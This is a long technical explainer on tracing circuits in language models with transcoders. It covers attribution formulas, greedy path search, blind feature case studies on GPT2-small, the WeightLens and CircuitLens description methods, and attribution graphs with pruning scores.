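$$z^{(i)}(x) \times \left(f'^{\top}\, J(x)\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\right)$$

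$J(x)$, the matrix of the MLP's gradients at the input $x$, replaces the simple dot product in the transcoder formula. It changes with $x$ because the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function depends on the neuron's total input, so both factors now depend on the prompt.

For the neuron from earlier that outputs $\max(0, P + Q - 1)$, the gradient with respect to $P$ is 1 when $P + Q$ is above 1 and 0 when it is below. When $P$ is 0.8, its contribution is therefore 0.8 if $Q$ is 1 and 0 if $Q$ is 0. The researcher can still calculate the contribution on each prompt, but she can infer little from it about the contribution on the next one.

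The transcoder formula is also input times gradient, but its gradient is constant. This is the gradient of a later feature's pre-activation (the value just before that feature's ReLU) with respect to an earlier feature's activation.

### Connections through attention heads

So far both features have been on the same token. To reach a later token, a feature's influence has to go through an attention head. With the attention scores held fixed, the contribution of source token $s$, through head $h$ at layer $l$, to the target feature on token $t$ is:

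$$\text{score}^{(l,h)}_{t,s} \times \left(\left(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$$

The formula maps the target feature's encoder vector back through the head's OV matrix to get a direction in the source token's residual stream. If the head attends to the source token, whatever lies along that direction there will raise the target feature's activation at token $t$.

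The source token's residual stream is a sum as well, so the researcher can split it up in the same way. An earlier feature $i$ at layer $k$, active on the source token, contributes:

$$z^{(k,i)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(k,s)}\right) \times \text{score}^{(l,h)}_{t,s} \times \left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(k,i)} \cdot \left(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

The last factor is again fixed and acts as a virtual weight for that head. The other two depend on the prompt. As an invented example, suppose that in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a feature on "Jordan" has an activation of 2.0, and its weight to a basketball feature on "of" through one head is 1.5. If the head's attention score from "of" to "Jordan" is 0.6, the contribution is 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8. With a score of 0.1, it would be 0.3.

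Because the score is held fixed, an earlier feature gets no credit for making the head attend to "Jordan".

### Normalisation

The formulas so far leave out LayerNorm, which GPT2-small applies before each attention or MLP sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Apart from the constant added by the shift, only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Every component's output therefore slightly changes how much every other component's output is scaled.

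Dunefsky and colleagues treat LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on the prompt. The constant is the length of the vector after normalisation divided by its length before. For example, if normalisation shrinks a vector from length 50 to length 25, each part of it shrinks by half. (Their appendix inverts this ratio, but the algebra works only this way.) The usual justification is that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions and many contributors, so one component rarely changes its length by much. The approximation is worst when a single component makes up a large part of the stream.

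This constant has little effect on conclusions about connections on the same token, because it multiplies every direct contribution to the target by the same amount, which changes their size but not their order. Comparisons between tokens need more care, because a contribution that comes through an attention head has also passed through the LayerNorm before that head, where the constant can differ between source tokens. The paper's pseudocode omits these constants and the attention heads in the target's own layer, so a reimplementation based on it needs to add both.

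### Adding up the routes in a cross-layer transcoder

A CLT feature writes to the MLP outputs of several layers, so it can affect a later feature through more than one of them. For example, a feature in layer 2 can affect one in layer 5 through the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4. If the dot products for those layers were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the connection between the two features on the same token would be 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5, ignoring attention and normalisation.

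Each of those outputs can also reach the target through attention heads, or through a chain of several heads in different layers. Ameisen and colleagues add up all these routes. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ with activation $a_s$, and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the attribution is:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{(\ell)}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

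The matrix $J^{(\ell)}$ combines every linear path between the two positions, through residual connections and the OV matrices of heads. Listing the paths one by one would be slow, so the team runs a single backward pass from the target feature, the operation that calculates gradients during training, and blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. Blocking it at the MLP outputs limits the result to direct connections. An effect that goes through an MLP in between must go through another feature, which has its own connections.

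Ameisen and colleagues also call everything after $a_s$ a virtual weight, but this weight includes the attention scores and normalisation divisors of one prompt, so it holds only for that prompt. Only the simple dot products hold for every prompt.

Their version also handles errors more strictly. It freezes normalisation at its actual values and includes the error terms as nodes, so the contributions add up exactly to the target's pre-activation on that prompt. A large contribution from error nodes shows that part of the explanation is missing, which the plain formula would not reveal.

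### Tracing a feature back to tokens

A token's embedding is part of the residual stream, so it directly contributes $e_t \cdot f_{\text{enc}}$. Researchers can calculate this number for every token in the vocabulary without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list of scores the feature's de-embedding. It is a pullback through the embedding matrix instead of a decoder matrix, and the highest-scoring tokens are those whose embeddings directly activate the feature most. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens are pieces of Polish surnames such as "kowski" and "owicz".

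De-embeddings work best in the first layer, where only that layer's attention heads have added anything to the embeddings. In later layers, the direct path from the embedding is one of many contributions and can be small. For example, a feature that activates on the second half of a quotation depends on information from other tokens, so its de-embedding may look like noise.

The researcher can get around this by going through the first layer. They compute the virtual weights from the first layer's transcoder features to the later feature, pick the features with the strongest weights, and look at their de-embeddings. This suits GPT2-small, whose first MLP may mainly build richer versions of the token embeddings, although the transcoder for this layer was one of the two least accurate in the set. The result still shows only which tokens could activate the later feature directly. It doesn't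 account for context, and a token near the top of the list may never appear when the feature is active.

### Searching for the paths that matter

These formulas give the contributors to one feature. To find a circuit, the researcher has to repeat the calculation for each contributor, and the number of possible paths grows very fast. For a target in the ninth layer of GPT2-small on the fortieth token, the first nine attention layers have 108 heads. Each head can bring information from 40 positions, which makes 4,320 combinations of head and source token, not counting transcoder features.

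Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search, meaning that it keeps the best options at each stage and never goes back to the ones it dropped:

1. Start with the target's encoder vector, on the chosen token of the chosen prompt.
2. Calculate the contribution of every feature in the earlier transcoders on that token, and of every earlier head from every source token.
3. Keep the $N$ largest. Each is now a path with one step.
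4. For each path, replace the vector with one that measures contributions at the new starting point.
5. Use the new vectors to score every possible next step back, and keep the best $N$ of all the extended paths.
6. Repeat until the paths are as long as the researcher wants, or reach the embeddings.

Step 4 lets the search continue through several layers. After the search moves back to an earlier feature, the old vector is no use, because it measures contributions to the target and the researcher now wants contributions to the target *through that feature*. If the current vector is $f'$, the new one is:

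$$f = \left(f' \cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\right) f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}$$

To continue the search from an earlier feature, the researcher multiplies that feature's encoder vector by the feature's connection to whatever comes next. For an attention head, the new vector is $\text{score} \times W_{OV}^{\top} f'$, and the search moves to the source token. In both cases, the researcher also multiplies by the LayerNorm constant.

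In the worked example, feature A has a virtual weight of 1.5 to the target, so the new vector is 1.5 times A's encoder vector. Suppose a still earlier feature E has an activation of 1.0 and a virtual weight of 0.8 to A. E contributes 0.8 to A, and 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the target through A. Every score in the search is therefore in the same units, so paths of the same length are comparable even when they run through different parts of the model.

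The bias problem recurs at each step. The new vector accounts for A's weighted input but not its bias, so the contributions of everything behind A won't quite add up to A's 3.0. The transcoder's error at each layer adds to the discrepancy, so longer paths are less reliable.

### Merging the paths into a graph

The search returns a list of paths, many of which overlap, so adding up the scores would count some contributions more than once. Suppose the list includes a path from E through A to the target, worth 1.2, and one from another feature, G, through A to the target, worth 0.9. A contributes 3.0 to the target, but counting that once for each path would give 6.0.

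Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this by counting each distinct route from a node to the target once. E's path and G's path share the same route from A onwards, so A gets 3.0. If A also contributed 0.4 to the target through an intermediate feature, that would be a different route, and A's total would be 3.4. They score the graph's edges the same way.

They then add error nodes to make the totals balance. E and G account for 2.1 of the 3.0 that A contributes directly, and an error node accounts for the other 0.9. These nodes cover more than the ones Ameisen and colleagues use, because they combine the transcoder's error with biases and all the paths that the search dropped. The researcher therefore can't tell which of these made an error node large. Running the search again with a higher $N$ helps to separate them. If the error node shrinks, the first search had dropped useful paths.

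### What a greedy search can miss

A small $N$ can easily miss influence that is spread across many features. Forty features that contribute 0.1 each add up to 4.0, more than A's 3.0, but none of them would make the list. A small $N$ can also miss a single feature that reaches the target by many weak routes.

Cancellation is harder to spot. A head's contribution from a source token is a total that may combine 2.0 from one feature on that token with -1.9 from another. Because the total is only 0.1, the search drops the head and never examines either feature. Yet on a prompt where the suppressing feature was inactive, the same head could be the main reason the target activates. A search that ranks contributions from most positive to most negative also tends to leave out suppression altogether. Ranking by absolute size fixes this, but it doesn't recover contributions that have already cancelled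 within a total.

One strong branch can also crowd out the others, because the search keeps only the best $N$ of all the extended paths. If paths that continue back from A fill all $N$ places, the graph could include a second contributor without showing what drives it.

These problems occur in practice. The code that Dunefsky and colleagues released with their forum post includes a study of a feature that activates mostly on the word "caught", in which they discuss how the greedy search missed part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the connections between all active nodes on the prompt, then remove the nodes whose combined influence along all paths is small. This handles thin and repeated routes much better, but the graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

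## Working out what an unknown feature does without reading its examples

After tracing what drives a feature, a researcher still has to work out what the feature responds to. Researchers usually run the model on a large amount of text, collect the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In their nine blind case studies of GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues waited to look at these passages until they had a hypothesis based on the feature's connections.

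### Why hide the text

Suppose a researcher reads twenty passages in which a feature activates on semicolons, then traces the feature and gets a list of fifty contributors, some easy to name and some not. She'll quickly notice the few related to semicolons and may be tempted to dismiss the rest as noise. The resulting circuit will seem to explain the feature, but the same list might have supported a different description equally well.

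Dunefsky and colleagues hid the activating text because they worried that confirmation bias would make transcoders look more useful and more interpretable than they are. In the longer term, they also hoped to use circuit analysis on much larger models, where looking for patterns in activating text might fail, so they wanted to know how much it could reveal without that text.

The strongest examples can also give a misleading picture of a feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses transcoders to study what finetuning changed in a model, measures how well automatic descriptions of transcoder features and of the model's neurons pick out activating text. The features scored slightly higher than the neurons on the strongest examples. On examples drawn evenly from all activating text, the features scored lower than the neurons, though still well above chance.

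A blind case study has three rules:

- The researcher may not see the tokens of any prompt. She picks prompts by their number in the dataset.
- She may run the model on a prompt and look at which features activate and how they drive each other, but not at the direct contributions of tokens.
- She may use anything that doesn't depend on a prompt, including virtual weights and de-embeddings.

A researcher following these rules can still learn something about the prompt from de-embeddings, as Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge. First-layer features often respond to particular tokens, so if one is active at some position, its de-embedding may come close to revealing the word there.

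They therefore also ran a restricted version, in which the researcher can't use input-dependent information about first-layer features, such as which ones are active on a prompt. She can still follow the fixed weights from a later feature back to the first layer, but she learns only what could activate it, not what did.

### Semicolons in citations

Their main example is the feature tc8[355], which is number 355 in the transcoder for GPT2-small's ninth layer. (The 8 is because the code counts layers from zero.)

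Dunefsky and colleagues started from a list of the inputs that activate the feature most, given only as pairs of numbers. The first pair was (5701, 37), meaning token 37 of prompt 5701, where the feature's activation was 11.91. They ran the greedy path search from that token and found contributions from the token itself and from several earlier ones, including tokens 31, 35 and 36.

They looked at token 37 first. Two first-layer features, 16632 and 9188, contributed strongly, and the de-embeddings of both were mostly semicolons. A seventh-layer feature, tc6[11831], also contributed strongly. Its de-embedding would be hard to trust this late in the model, so they looked at its fixed connections from the first layer, which also pointed to semicolons. The current token was almost certainly a semicolon.

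Semicolons are common in ordinary text, but here the contributions from earlier tokens came from first-layer features for years, surnames and opening parentheses. A semicolon preceded by all of these suggests a list of references, such as the invented "(Smith, 1998; Jones, 2003)". Dunefsky and colleagues therefore hypothesised that tc8[355] activates on semicolons in academic citations.

They then analysed a second prompt the same way, still without seeing its text, and the evidence was again consistent with citations. When they read the examples, they found that their hypothesis was correct.

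Passages with citations have many things in common, including years, parentheses, technical vocabulary and a formal style. Someone reading only the examples can't tell which of these activate the feature. The trace identified a few specific clues that contributed to its activation.

The trace doesn't show exactly where the feature stops responding. "The composers (Chopin, 1810; Liszt, 1811)" contains a parenthesis, surnames, years and a semicolon, but it is a list of birth years rather than a citation. Neither the trace nor a list of top examples that happen to be citations rules out a strong activation there. To find out, a researcher would have to write sentences like this one and run the model on them.

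### The results of the nine studies

All nine features came from the same ninth-layer transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues counted five of the studies as successes, two as near successes and two as failures. Although less certain than it looks, this is a good result for a method that starts with no readable text.

One reason is the sample size. A standard way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate $p$. The lower end is the rate at which five or more successes in nine studies would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would:

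$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{9-k}=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx 0.21$$

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{9}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{9-k}=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx 0.86$$

Based on these nine studies, the method could therefore work on anywhere from about a fifth of features to most of them. Counting near successes raises the total to seven out of nine, with an interval of 40% to 97%. These intervals account only for chance in which features were selected, not for the possibility that another layer or model would be harder.

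The grading is a bigger concern. The researchers who proposed each hypothesis also decided whether the text agreed with it. Confirmation bias can return here, because someone who expects citations will be generous to a passage that is nearly a citation. One of the five successes was on a feature that Dunefsky and colleagues describe as largely uninterpretable, so it's hard to say what a correct hypothesis about it would be. Without that study, the count is four out of nine and the interval is 14% to 79%.

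For a stricter test that takes little effort, someone outside the project could try to match the nine hypotheses to the nine sets of examples, presented in shuffled order. Random matching gets one right on average, so six or seven correct matches would be strong evidence that the hypotheses are informative. A second group could try to guess what each feature does from its de-embedding alone, which would show how much the circuit analysis adds to the simplest method available.

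The main text reports that six of eight studies were restricted, but the results table lists seven of nine. The table is probably more reliable because it covers every study.

### What went wrong in the harder cases

The two failures were tc8[479] and tc8[9030], both in restricted studies. That leaves five restricted studies that succeeded or nearly did.

The restriction makes these failures hard to interpret. In the citation study, the decisive clues were the first-layer features active at each position, which researchers can't see under the restricted rules. A researcher working on tc8[479] had to rely on what could activate the earlier features that feed into it, and if many different tokens could, she had no good way to choose among them. The failures may therefore be due to the rules, the transcoder, or features that depend on a combination of words with no single typical token. Testing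 the same two features under the ordinary rules would have helped to separate these explanations, but only with a new researcher who had not seen the answers.

The study of tc8[235], the feature for "caught", exposed a problem that the choice of rules doesn't affect. The original model clearly separates two uses of the word. On "He was caught", the feature's activation was 19.97, while on "He caught the ball" it was 0.81. Dunefsky and colleagues then replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and ran the same sentences:

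| | "He was caught" | "He caught the ball" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.97 | 0.81 | about 25 |
| Model with transcoders | 16.45 | 9.00 | about 1.8 |

The transcoders kept most of the response to the first sentence but lost most of the distinction. They poorly reproduce whatever the original MLPs do to suppress the feature when somebody catches a ball. Tracing through the transcoders can't recover a mechanism that is largely missing from them.

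This kind of error is easy to miss in a blind study. A researcher who traced only strongly activating prompts would find good evidence for the word "caught" and might stop there. The error appears only when the researcher also tests a similar sentence on which the feature should not activate. Comparing the two sentences with and without the transcoders takes only four short runs, so it is worth doing for any feature whose description includes a condition, such as "caught, but only in the passive".

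### Describing features from weights automatically

Nine studies by hand can't show how often the method works across thousands of features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated much of the process. Their first method, WeightLens, needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write descriptions, which makes it the closest automatic counterpart to a blind case study. It goes through the model from early layers to late ones and treats each feature in three steps:

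1. **Find candidate tokens.** Calculate the feature's de-embedding, and keep only tokens whose scores are extreme outliers. For Gemma-2-2b, this means at least 4.5 standard deviations from the average.
2. **Inherit tokens from earlier features.** Calculate the virtual weights from the features of every earlier transcoder, keep those more than 3 standard deviations out, and add the tokens that already describe them.
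3. **Check the candidates.** Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and discard the token if the feature doesn't activate.

The description lists the surviving tokens, with different forms of the same word merged. It can also include the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, which the method finds by multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix.

The third step is needed because the first two let in a lot of noise. With about 16,000 features in each transcoder, a threshold of 3 standard deviations would let through around 20 features per earlier layer even if the weights were random and followed a bell curve. For example, Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2b that responds mainly to plant-dwelling insects, especially larvae, yet one of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

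The second step can show what a feature does when its de-embedding is useless. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b activates on forms of the word "all", but the top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. It does have a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose de-embedding is "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", that earlier feature contributed 8.03 to feature 8684, nearly as much as the 8.91 from the embedding of "all" itself.

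The right token was the largest direct contributor on the prompt but didn't appear at the top of the de-embedding. The de-embeddings used to solve the citation study came from the first layer of GPT2-small, where they work best. De-embeddings of a late-layer feature in Gemma could easily mislead a researcher.

### How many features this covers

WeightLens found a description that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT2-small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2b and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders came from different groups, so the gap partly reflects differences between transcoders as well as models. All nine blind case studies used GPT2-small, which was by far the easiest of the three.

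In Gemma and Llama, the features that can be described from their weights are mostly in early layers, with a drop in the middle and a partial recovery later. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the models' method of encoding word positions, which GPT2-small doesn't use, may cause the drop. They found layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b the hardest to describe this way. Most of its features depend heavily on context, so no list of tokens would describe them.

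Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found something similar for SAEs. They counted a feature as semantic if the output tokens it promotes most form a coherent group. They judged this using fixed thresholds for how similar the tokens' spellings and embeddings are and how concentrated the scores are. About a quarter of features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The share depends on the thresholds, which they calibrated by hand.

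They also tested whether the weights predict how the model behaves when it runs. They removed one semantic feature at a time on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Weights can therefore be a good guide to a feature's effect on the output when they point to a clear group of tokens, but for most features they don't point to one.

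Even when the share is low, the remaining features may still have a function. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to without corresponding to any recognisable token. Neither a de-embedding nor a list of promoted tokens would reveal this role.

### Better at naming than at covering everything

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored their descriptions with FADE, a set of four measures that use a language model as the judge. **Clarity** measures whether a language model can use the description to write new text that activates the feature. **Responsiveness** measures whether the feature activates more on text that fits the description than on other text. **Purity** is lower if the feature also activates on text that doesn't fit the description. **Faithfulness** measures whether strengthening or suppressing the feature changes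 how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

They compared WeightLens with two methods that rely on activating text: the descriptions on Neuronpedia, and MaxAct*, which gives a language model 15 examples drawn from the feature's 1,000 strongest activations. These are the average scores over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2b that they report:

| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
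|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens did noticeably better on clarity. A short list of tokens is easy to turn into text that activates the feature, while a summary of examples is often too general. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "words describing colors or materials", which covers a lot of text.

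WeightLens did worse on purity because its descriptions tend to be incomplete. For example, one feature in layer 3 activates on code that draws graphs with matplotlib, a Python library, and also on the word "receptor". WeightLens found "receptor" and confirmed it. It also found a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted", but dropped those words because the layer 3 feature doesn't activate on them alone. The resulting description is correct but omits the feature's main use. In layer 10, where the gap was widest, WeightLens scored 0.29 on purity and MaxAct* scored 0.55.

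The comparison also probably makes WeightLens look better than it is, because WeightLens is scored only on features it could describe, and these tend to be the ones that respond to particular tokens. For the features it couldn't describe, the descriptions based on activating text were usually poor too, so these features may be hard to put into words.

No method did well on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is partly because other features can compensate when one is changed. Changing a group of features together might give a more informative score. These results provide almost no evidence that any of the descriptions capture how a feature affects the model's output.

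### Using the circuit to decide which text matters

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens. It gives a language model pieces of activating text, so it isn't blind, but it uses the circuit to choose those pieces.

The method samples 100 activating passages per feature from the whole range of activation strengths. In each passage, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed most to the activation through attention heads, and hides the rest. It can also keep the output tokens that the feature helped to produce. It then groups passages in which similar features and heads drove the activation, has the language model describe each group, and merges the descriptions.

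Hiding the tokens that don't contribute to a feature's activation can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in full passages. Feature 619 in layer 12 activates on many different nouns, and a reader could easily miss the small words in front of them. Leaving only the contributing tokens showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or pointed to, as indicated by words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

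A feature's output can matter even more than the words it activates on. Feature 91 in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". That effect is much more useful than the list of activating words to a researcher trying to place the feature in a circuit.

CircuitLens depends heavily on how much text it has to choose from. In the small setting, it used 24 million tokens. In the large one, it used the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct* and sampled from the strongest activations. The averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2b are:

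| Measure | CircuitLens, small | CircuitLens, small, with WeightLens | CircuitLens, large | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Responsiveness | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Purity | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, since both methods draw on the same text. In that comparison, using the circuit improved clarity a lot and responsiveness a little, and left purity about the same. With the small dataset, CircuitLens did much worse than MaxAct* on responsiveness and purity, and adding the tokens from WeightLens closed only part of the gap. The sampling method changed along with the amount of text, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference. In layer 12, clarity was only 0.27 even in the large setting.

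The method takes a moderate amount of computing time for a few features and a substantial amount for a whole model. On one A100 graphics card, recording the activations takes about 5 hours. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes another 8 hours, and tracing their effect on 15 output tokens adds about 12 hours. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers with about 16,000 features in each, so a researcher would normally run the method only on the features in her circuit.

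More recent tools for labelling circuits also combine connections with text. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model write one description of the text that drives a unit and another of the continuations the unit contributes to. The instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) treat activating text as the primary evidence and use the prompt being traced only to settle ambiguities. They also describe promoted output tokens as potentially noisy, but give them a lot of weight when they form a clear pattern.

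A researcher who uses such tools can keep most of the benefit of a blind study by tracing the feature before she reads its label or examples. From the trace, she can write down what the feature should respond to and a few similar inputs that should leave it inactive. Then she can read examples from its whole range of activation and test the inputs she predicted would not activate it. If she reads the automatic label first, she can't find out whether the circuit would have led her to it.

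## Tracing an output back through one prompt

A behaviour usually depends on many features spread over several layers and tokens, so knowing what one feature responds to rarely explains it. To explain it, a researcher builds an attribution graph by starting from the model's output on one prompt and working backwards to the words that produced it.

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Their 18-layer model completes the acronym with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably has to work out the acronym from the words in the prompt.

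### Building a copy of the model for one prompt

A model that runs entirely on transcoders often gives a different answer from the original, so a graph traced through it might explain an output that the original never produced. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by building a local replacement model, which is meant for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP's output, every head's attention pattern, and the numbers that normalisation divides by.
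2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. At each layer and token, add a constant error term to make up for what the transcoder missed.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

After step 3, the output that stands in for the MLP at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is:

$$\tilde{y}^{(\ell,t)} = \hat{y}^{(\ell,t)} + \left(y_{\text{rec}}^{(\ell,t)} - \hat{y}_{\text{rec}}^{(\ell,t)}\right)$$

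The first term is the transcoder's current output. The bracketed term is the error: the MLP's recorded output minus the transcoder's reconstruction on the same run. Without any intervention, the two transcoder terms cancel and leave the MLP's real output, so every later activation and logit matches the original exactly.

This match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose a poor transcoder approximates the earlier neuron, which outputs $\max(0, P + Q - 1)$, as $0.9P$. When $P$ and $Q$ are both 1, the neuron outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.9, so the error term is 0.1 and the totals agree. If a researcher then sets $Q$ to 0, the neuron's output drops to 0, but the local replacement model still gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The replacement model leaves out the neuron's dependence on $Q$, but the outputs don't show this until the input changes.

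### What the graph contains

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the embedding of one token in the prompt | no | yes |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes | yes |
| Error | what the transcoder missed in one MLP's output at one position | no | yes |
| Output | one candidate for the next token | yes | no |

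An error node has no incoming edges because it is a constant, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

A graph can have several output nodes. The circuit-tracer library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which helps explain why the model chose one token over another. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies why Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the article that fits "accountant". Features for the planned word carried only a small share of the influence on the output. According to the paper, much of the rest probably came from features that call for an article of some kind, and so promote "a" and "an" equally. Tracing the difference between the two logits would largely cancel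 the influence of these features.

An edge's weight is the amount that its source directly adds to its target. For a feature, this is its activation times the virtual weight for that prompt, as calculated earlier for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). For a token or error node, which has no activation, the weight is:

$$A_{s \to t} = v_s^{\top}\, J\, v_t$$

Here $v_s$ is the token's embedding or the error vector. The vector $v_t$ is the target's encoder vector, or for an output node, the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. $J$ is the matrix from the CLT formula that combines every linear path from source to target. It is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the entries of one vector change with the entries of another. Leaving aside the normalisation divisors, it is a sum over those paths:

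$$J = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each path $p$ has one step per layer. If the path stays on the same token at step $i$, $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix. If it moves through an attention head, $\pi_i$ is the head's attention score times its OV matrix. For example, suppose two heads carry a direction from "Digital" to the last token. The first has an attention score of 0.5 and an OV matrix that doubles the direction's size, and the second has a score of 0.2 and an OV matrix that leaves its size unchanged. Together, the two paths multiply the direction by 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2.

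One backward pass from the target gives $J v_t$ for every earlier layer and token. The dot products of these vectors with the sources' output vectors are the target's incoming edges. Each target needs its own pass, so a ten-token prompt with a hundred active features per token needs about a thousand passes. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues save time by starting at the outputs and computing incoming edges only for the features that seem most influential so far.

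### Measuring influence along every path

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect.

They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ be the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns. $A$ contains the influence along paths of one step, $A^2$ along paths of two steps, and so on. The total is:

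$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. The series always ends because edges only run forwards, so no path can go on forever.

Suppose, in an invented graph, that an output takes 0.6 of its input from feature F and 0.4 from an error node. F takes 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from a second error node. The influences on the output are:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Total |
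|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| First error node | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Token | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second error node | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error. Tokens account for 0.3 of the influence and errors for 0.7, so the graph traces less than a third of the output to the words of the prompt, even though most of the output's direct input comes from feature F. These totals already include F's 0.6, which F passes on from the token and the second error.

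Taking absolute values counts suppression as much as support, so two features that nearly cancel each other both stay in the graph, whereas a greedy search can miss them. But a node's influence score doesn't show whether the node raised or lowered the output, so the researcher has to check the signed edges.

### Pruning the graph

The pruning algorithm first ranks the nodes by their average influence on the outputs, weighted by each output's probability, and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. The 80% is only a rough measure of what survives, because nodes on the same path each count towards the total. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to get graphs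 of a manageable size. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the tokens to the output through features alone, without starting at an error. In the invented graph, it is 0.3. The completeness score gives partial credit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which uses both scores, defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.6 of its input from a feature, while F has a weight of 0.6 and gets 0.5 from a token:

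$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.56$$

Ameisen and colleagues give the scores for two example graphs of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both graphs use the default pruning:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

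These scores come from one prompt, but the CLT also scored higher across the test prompts. The large gap in replacement probably comes from path length. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step has about a 20% chance of ending at an error, longer paths are less likely to reach a token. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives about 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives about 0.40, both close to the actual scores. The fit may be partly luck, since the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it shows how a small difference at each step can add up.

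The shorter paths can omit detail, though. On the analogy prompt, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not show. If the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the CLT's simpler graph is less accurate.

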